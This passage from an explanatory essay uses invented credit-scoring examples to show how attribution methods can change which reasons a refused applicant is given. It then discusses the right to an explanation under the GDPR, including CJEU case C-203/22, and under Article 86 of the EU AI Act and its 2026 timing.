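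An aligned model would not settle the question either. As with the drug dose, a pseudo-linear model can divide the joint effect of 4 between its coefficients in different ways. Let each factor be 1 if it counts against the applicant and 0 if it does not. The first version in the table below sets the coefficient for utilisation to 4 times the value for short history, the second does the reverse, and the third gives each a coefficient of 2 times the other's value. (This comparison is not in the paper either.) For the refused applicant, the contributions are:

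| Short history | High utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Utilisation and delinquency |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | Credit history and delinquency |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency and inquiries |

The three versions give every applicant the same score, and all three explanations are aligned, but each version leads to a different notice. A lender that did not want to argue about its utilisation figures could choose a version that keeps them out of the top two.

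The simplest remedy in this example is to name all four factors. The official interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. If a model used dozens of factors, the lender would still have to choose among them. Another remedy is to treat the pair as one reason, "short credit history combined with high utilisation", which would have a share of 4 and come first. The Wells Fargo procedure groups features before calculating anything, so the grouping can determine which reasons an applicant sees.

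The same difficulty arises with an ordinary scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. The official interpretation lets a lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. It also allows a comparison with the average for all applicants. With invented numbers, the two methods can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
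|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Income | 20 | 24 | 35 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 8 points short on residence and 4 on income, so residence is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 10 points short on residence and 15 on income, so income is the main reason. Both notices would follow a permitted method and describe the scorecard accurately.

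Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the pass mark, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and show where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, although its published example uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues' argument seems right for applicants who want to qualify next time. But it depends on the purpose of the notice, and more information about the model would not remove the need to consider that purpose. This is a practical example of what they mean by calling faithfulness incompletely specified.

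Interactions between factors add a further problem, because both methods in the interpretation require each factor to have its own score. Factors in a scorecard do, but in the credit example neither short history nor high utilisation can be scored without knowing the value of the other.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth ten euros a month. The company relied on an automated assessment of her credit standing by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that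 Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her the required information nor adequately explained why it could not.

The Court of Justice held that a company in this position has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the customer to see which personal data it used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation is enough.

The ruling therefore requires the company to explain the actual basis in terms the customer can understand. A general description of how credit scores usually work would not be enough because it might not match what the company did, nor would a full record of the computation, because the customer could not understand it.

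In one respect this goes further than the American rules, which let a lender name a factor without explaining its effect. A European company has to explain how it used the data. In the credit example, it would probably have to tell the applicant that short history and high utilisation count only in combination, which a list of two reasons leaves out.

An aligned explanation might not meet this standard. The version of the credit model that assigns the whole joint effect to utilisation gives credit history a contribution of zero, although the model used it. That zero could mislead a customer, just as the zero for tablet strength could mislead a nurse. A truthful description written after the decision could avoid this, and the Court's standard concerns what the description conveys, regardless of when the company produces it.

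SmarterArticles doubts that the ruling will help people much, citing several research papers from 2026. In one, three researchers in Germany show that the most popular explanation methods cannot tell people whether the decision about them was wrong. Aligned explanations seem to have the same limitation. An explanation could show CK that an unpaid debt had lowered her score, but she would need other evidence to prove that the debt was not hers.

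The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

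Article 86 requires an intelligible explanation more clearly than it requires the actual basis for the decision. It does not use the words "accurate" or "actually", though courts may well decide that a false explanation cannot be meaningful. A true explanation could also give little information. A bank might reply, "The system rated you as high risk, and we refuse high-risk applicants." That describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but gives no reason for the rating. The reply would not meet the standard in BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC is a European consumer group that campaigned for the right.

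Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, though this is not entirely clear. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. But for these systems, the amended timetable postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, according to Holistic AI's reproduction of it in *Article 113*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date applies. An Austrian government guide, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the same date before the amendment.

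However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Those rules will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system, and so owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. A customer could reply that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed the article itself if they had wanted to.

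The reasons for the delay slightly favour the customer. The amending regulation attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being in place on time, but a bank can tell a customer why it refused a loan without either. The GDPR may make the dispute less important for people in CK's position, because Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.
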